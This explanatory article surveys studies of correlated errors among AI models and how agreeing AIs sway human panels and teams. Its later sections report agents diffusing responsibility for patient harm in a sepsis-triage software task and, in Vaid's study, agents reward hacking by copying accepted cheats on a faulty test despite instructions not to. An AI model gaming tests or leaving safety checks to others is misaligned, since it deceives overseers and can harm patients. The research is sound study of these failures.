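The number of effective votes does not measure a panel's accuracy. In one of Hossain's tests, the three leading models counted as only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

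Human panels may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks. But the "correct" answer in these tasks was whatever most of 100 people chose, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. This makes people look more independent than they are.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger gap between AI models and people in forecasting. The errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

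### Choosing a second model

A common precaution is to have a model from a different company do the review. Hossain and colleagues found that this made little difference among leading models, whose errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the precaution of pairing models from different families, using 15 openly available models. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier,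 the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

How often two reviewers miss the same problem depends on each one's error rate as well as on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Hossain's three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56. By the joint-miss formula, two such models would both be wrong on about 5% of cases. Two of the smaller models, with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, would both be wrong on 16%. A low correlation therefore does not make up for two weak reviewers. A leading model and a smaller one had a correlation of 0.07, and the version of the formula for unequal error rates has both wrong on just under 4% of cases, slightly fewer than for two leading models. However, this pair would produce more false alarms,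 because the smaller model would wrongly contradict the leading one in about 30% of cases, compared with about 3% for a second leading model. The safest way to choose is to try each pair on cases with known answers and count both the shared errors and the false alarms.

When nobody knows the correct answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about opposite statements. If two models both accept that one number is below another and also that it is above it, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum number of shared errors. This count misses every case in which both models accept only the false statement, which are the errors a careful auditor would most like to find.

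### Advice from several AIs

A person who consults several AIs also has to decide what their agreement means. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba had 260 people in Japan predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Each person judged 50 cases from one of these tasks. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees that were each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote their explanations.

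People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. With three, they were right about 74% of the time on incomes, compared with 71% with one, and the gain on dating was similar. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the five had made independent errors, their majority would have been right 84% of the time, but they were trees built from the same data and probably shared many mistakes.

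People usually followed unanimous advice. On the income task, people whose correct first answer contradicted all three AIs kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. With five advisers on the reoffending task, people changed their answer to match a unanimous panel in 67% of disagreements, but in only 38% when one AI dissented. An ally had a similar effect in Asch's conformity experiments. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident and their answers did not improve significantly.

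Tsuchiya and Baba used dissents that arose where the trees happened to disagree, rather than assigning them at random, and people may have found those cases different in other ways. Following a unanimous panel was also often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. The danger is treating five similar models as five separate opinions. A display could help by showing how often the models have been wrong together.

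### When an AI confirms a team's wrong answer

An AI can also strengthen a mistake that people made before consulting it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI assistants. On the questions that teams discussed, the players agreed on an answer before seeing two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores. They could then change their answer.

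Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, but that rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

A team that goes by majority vote will count two votes for its wrong answer and one against. Collecting first answers privately does not prevent this, because the same clue can mislead the team and the AI independently. The AIs' confidence scores didn't help either, since teams that used them to choose an answer were right only 52% of the time.

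The 64.5% figure comes from observing games, and such cases must have been rare given the low overall rate. Questions that fool both skilled players and an AI are probably unusually deceptive, so the players might have kept their answers even without the AI's support. An experiment that hid the AI's agreement from some teams could test whether that support made a difference.

Players learned which AI to trust when the two disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% later. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question also made players more likely to give up a wrong answer. Both results suggest that a reviewer should ask what evidence an agreeing AI has before counting its agreement as support.

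### Why teams of AI agents leave problems to one another

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, can also work in teams without people. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues, compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but no version could do both. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

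The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than the single agents' software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, the same model's team fell only three points short of the single agent. Testing a single agent therefore does not show how a team of them will behave.

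To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another model read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents had passed the problem to somebody else or explained it away. Across all five models, single agents' detection rate for sepsis was 24 points higher than that of basic teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points.

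This is good evidence that neglected checks explain much of the gap on the sepsis task, but it isn't proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each judgement. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

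| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Group chat almost closed the gap on sepsis for Mythos Preview but did not help an older model, Opus 4.6. Mutual critique did not reliably help either, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because each reviewer approved one part of the software, and a part can work as specified while the finished product sends sick patients home. Telling every agent to take personal responsibility for the whole also failed to close the gap, and each of the eight could still leave the final test to the other seven.

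The safety lead was one coding agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. Teams with a lead tested the software and fixed problems more often. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the system, which may be why it worked best with a lead.

Software that treated everyone for sepsis would catch every case, at great expense, so a higher score on the task does not always mean better decisions. The team with both remedies caught more cases than the single agent, so it may have been more cautious than necessary. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, also tested only Anthropic's Claude models.

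### Copying what a colleague got away with

Agents can also learn from one another that a rule does not matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. Among agents that could read a record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

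This effect is only partly social, because the record also showed agents how to cheat. Vaid separated the social influence from the demonstration by showing the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. Whose work it was mattered less. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it appeared as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

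An honest agent's warning that the test was faulty also had less effect when the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it gave no verdict. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

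Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

### What AI agents can tell us about people

The findings about responsibility and imitation apply most directly to people who manage teams of AI agents. For human teams, they are better treated as ideas to test. Language models learn from human writing and may reproduce human habits, but similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent may ignore a fault outside its assigned part because it is following instructions closely, while a nurse or engineer may do so because they are tired, afraid of a superior or relying on a colleague.

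Members of a human team also know different things. All the agents in each of Srinivasan's teams ran on the same model, so they had less to learn from group chat and mutual critique than people with different training might. Human teams could therefore benefit more from discussion than the table suggests. They could also do worse, because a human safety lead may lack the rank to overrule a colleague, while the agents' lead could change any file.

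The sizes of the effects are even less likely to carry over to people. In Asch's original experiment, people went along with a wrong majority on 37% of trials, while 94% of Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to use agents' rates to predict what people will do.

The case for a named lead is stronger than for the other remedies, because Meta's experiment with named code reviewers offers some evidence from people, at least on speed. Researchers could give human teams a task like the sepsis one, assign a lead with real authority to half of the teams, and count how often somebody tests the finished product. Experiments on AI agents can help researchers choose what to try with people. The analysis of the sepsis task alone covered 1,054 runs, far more than would be practical with teams of nine people.
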